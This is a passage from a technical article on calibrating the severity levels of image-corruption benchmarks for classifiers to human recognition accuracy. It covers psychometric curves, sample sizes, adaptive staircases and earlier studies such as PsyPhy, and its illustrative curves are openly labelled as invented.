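x = 0.6 × (1/F - 1)^(1/3) = 0.46

so level 3 noise should have a standard deviation of 0.46. For contrast, suppose the curve is F = 1/(1 + (0.05/c)²), where c is the share of contrast kept. The same targets then give:

| New level | Human accuracy | Noise, standard deviation | Contrast kept |
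|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.27 | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.37 | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.46 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.53 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.62 | 4.8% |

Both curves are invented, but they roughly match the human results on noise and contrast. On this scale, ImageNet-C's level 5 noise (0.38) would be about level 2, while its level 5 contrast (5%) would be almost level 5.

The designer should then test the new levels on viewers and photographs that weren't used to fit the curves. If people score 70% on level 3 noise and 58% on level 3 contrast, at least one curve is wrong, and the corruption strengths based on it need adjusting.

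### How many answers would 15 types need?

At 480 trials per curve, 15 corruption types would need 7,200 answers, or 20 hours of viewing at 10 seconds each. This is a rough minimum. Wichmann and Hill's simulations had only two answer choices, which makes thresholds less precise. McKee, Klein and Teller (1985), in *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions*, found that thresholds from forced-choice tasks with two options are about twice as variable as those from yes-or-no tasks. More answer choices would improve precision, but the simulations also didn't include photographs that differed in difficulty.

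A more cautious plan would estimate accuracy at each strength to within about 5 percentage points. Near 50% accuracy, that takes around 400 answers, ideally one for each of 400 photographs:

| Stage | Conditions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the curves | 15 types at 8 strengths | 48,000 |
| Check the new levels | 15 types at 5 levels | 30,000 |
| Total | | 78,000 |

If each viewer judged 300 photographs, this would take 260 people about 50 minutes each and produce 78,000 answers, slightly fewer than Geirhos and colleagues collected for their 2018 study. The first stage could probably be smaller, since a fitted curve combines the results from all eight strengths.

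Collecting the same number of answers on fewer photographs would make the estimate less precise. Suppose 40 photographs each got ten answers, and each photograph was recognizable either to everyone or to no one. The 400 answers would then give no more information than 40, and the margin of error would grow from 5 to about 15 percentage points.

Adaptive methods save fewer trials here than in a typical vision experiment, because the designer needs a whole curve of accuracy against corruption strength and many photographs. A few short adaptive staircases for each corruption type would still show roughly where accuracy falls, and the main experiment could then use fixed strengths around that point.

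Adaptive methods can save many trials in other settings. Lesmes, Jeon and colleagues report in *Bayesian adaptive estimation of threshold versus contrast external noise functions* that measuring how noise affects contrast thresholds at several accuracy levels often took more than 2,000 trials. They developed an adaptive method to reduce that number.

### A photograph works only once

Standard vision experiments can show the same faint stripes hundreds of times, but they can't reuse a photograph of a toucan this way because a viewer who has recognized it once will remember it. Dodge and Karam reduced this problem by showing the strongest corruption first. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) went further and used each class only once per person, so that people couldn't learn during the test.

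A staircase or QUEST run therefore needs a new photograph for every trial, so it measures a threshold for the set of photographs as a whole. To find the threshold for a single photograph, the experimenter has to show each corruption strength to different people. With eight strengths and ten viewers for each, one photograph needs 80 people per corruption type. Doing this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 15 corruption types would take 60 million answers, so calibrated levels can realistically match only average difficulty.

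### Why the pooled curve is flatter

Because photographs differ in threshold, the pooled curve is flatter than the curve for any one of them. If single photographs have bell-shaped spreads of width s, and their thresholds also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of d, the width of the pooled curve is

√(s² + d²)

Suppose s is 0.05 and d is 0.15, in units of noise, and the average threshold is 0.60. The pooled curve then has a width of 0.16, so it is about a third as steep as the curve for a single photograph. At a noise of 0.60, average recognition is 50%, but only 26% of the photographs have recognition rates between 16% and 84%. Nearly everyone recognizes about half of the other photographs, and almost no one recognizes the rest.

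This can mislead QUEST, which assumes that the threshold stays the same from trial to trial. In the invented run above, QUEST would calculate that an error at a noise of 0.30 is 14 times more probable under a threshold of 0.30 than under one of 0.85, even though the error might have occurred because the photograph showed a small bird in a cluttered tree. The experimenter should set the slope from pilot data on many photographs, or estimate it with the psi method.

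Corruptions matched on average human accuracy can also differ in how that accuracy is spread across photographs. Two corruptions could both have 60% accuracy at level 4, even if most photographs are moderately hard under one and either easy or unrecognizable under the other. A designer who cares about label preservation should report both the average and the spread.

### Settings that don't make the picture steadily harder

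Levitt lists several assumptions behind threshold methods, but the staircase strictly requires only that accuracy change consistently in one direction as corruption strength increases. Some corruptions may violate this assumption. Adding brightness might make a very dark photograph easier to see before washing it out, and ImageNet-C's elastic transformation combines a skew that weakens and ripples that strengthen as severity increases.

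Suppose accuracy falls to 70%, recovers to 85% and then falls again without recovering. It passes 79.4% three times, and a staircase could settle at either the first or the last, depending on where it started. A fitted curve that can only fall would smooth over the dip and give the wrong strengths. For elastic transformation, the designer could keep the skew constant and vary only the ripples, then check that accuracy falls steadily.

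Some targets may also be impossible to reach. JPEG quality can't go below 1, and large objects may still be recognizable at that setting. The designer would then have to choose a higher accuracy for level 5, or accept that JPEG compression doesn't have a level 5.

The calibrated strengths apply only to the answer categories and viewing conditions used to measure them, so dividing the categories into breeds or changing the viewing time would require new measurements.

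### What researchers have done so far

PsyPhy is the most direct attempt to apply these methods to image classifiers. RichardWebster and colleagues tested five networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, on blur, salt-and-pepper noise, brightness, contrast, sharpness and partial covering. For each class, they started with the photograph that the network classified most confidently, then made 200 altered versions at increasing strengths, with the smallest steps near the original. They evaluated about 9 million images.

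Starting from the best photograph ensures the network's accuracy begins near its maximum. But the resulting thresholds apply to the pictures that are easiest for that network, and it would probably fail at weaker corruption on an average photograph.

Their human data are much more limited. The 24 participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds, and each person judged five images per alteration. This gives about 120 answers per data point, with a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Each alteration was shown at only one strength, so the data don't show how human accuracy changes with strength. In the classification task, participants chose from three answers, while the networks had 1,000. People did better than the networks in most cases, but worse on reduced contrast and increased brightness. On brightness they were about 9% behind the best network, which is close to the margin of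 error.

RichardWebster and colleagues also compared alterations by the area under each network's curve. They warn that for settings with no natural maximum, such as the width of a blur, the area depends on the maximum the experimenter chooses. ImageNet-C's average over five chosen levels has the same weakness.

Later work has mostly applied the approach to networks. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) used it on software that recognizes the same person in different camera images. The paper also describes a follow-up to PsyPhy on face recognition, and Psychlab, in which people and computer agents can do the same visual tests.

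Among corruption benchmarks, LAION-C came closest to calibrating its levels to humans, but its rule sets only the top level, and a network's failure alone could satisfy it. Rouse and Hemami wanted recognition thresholds to judge how useful an image is, not to set a benchmark's levels.
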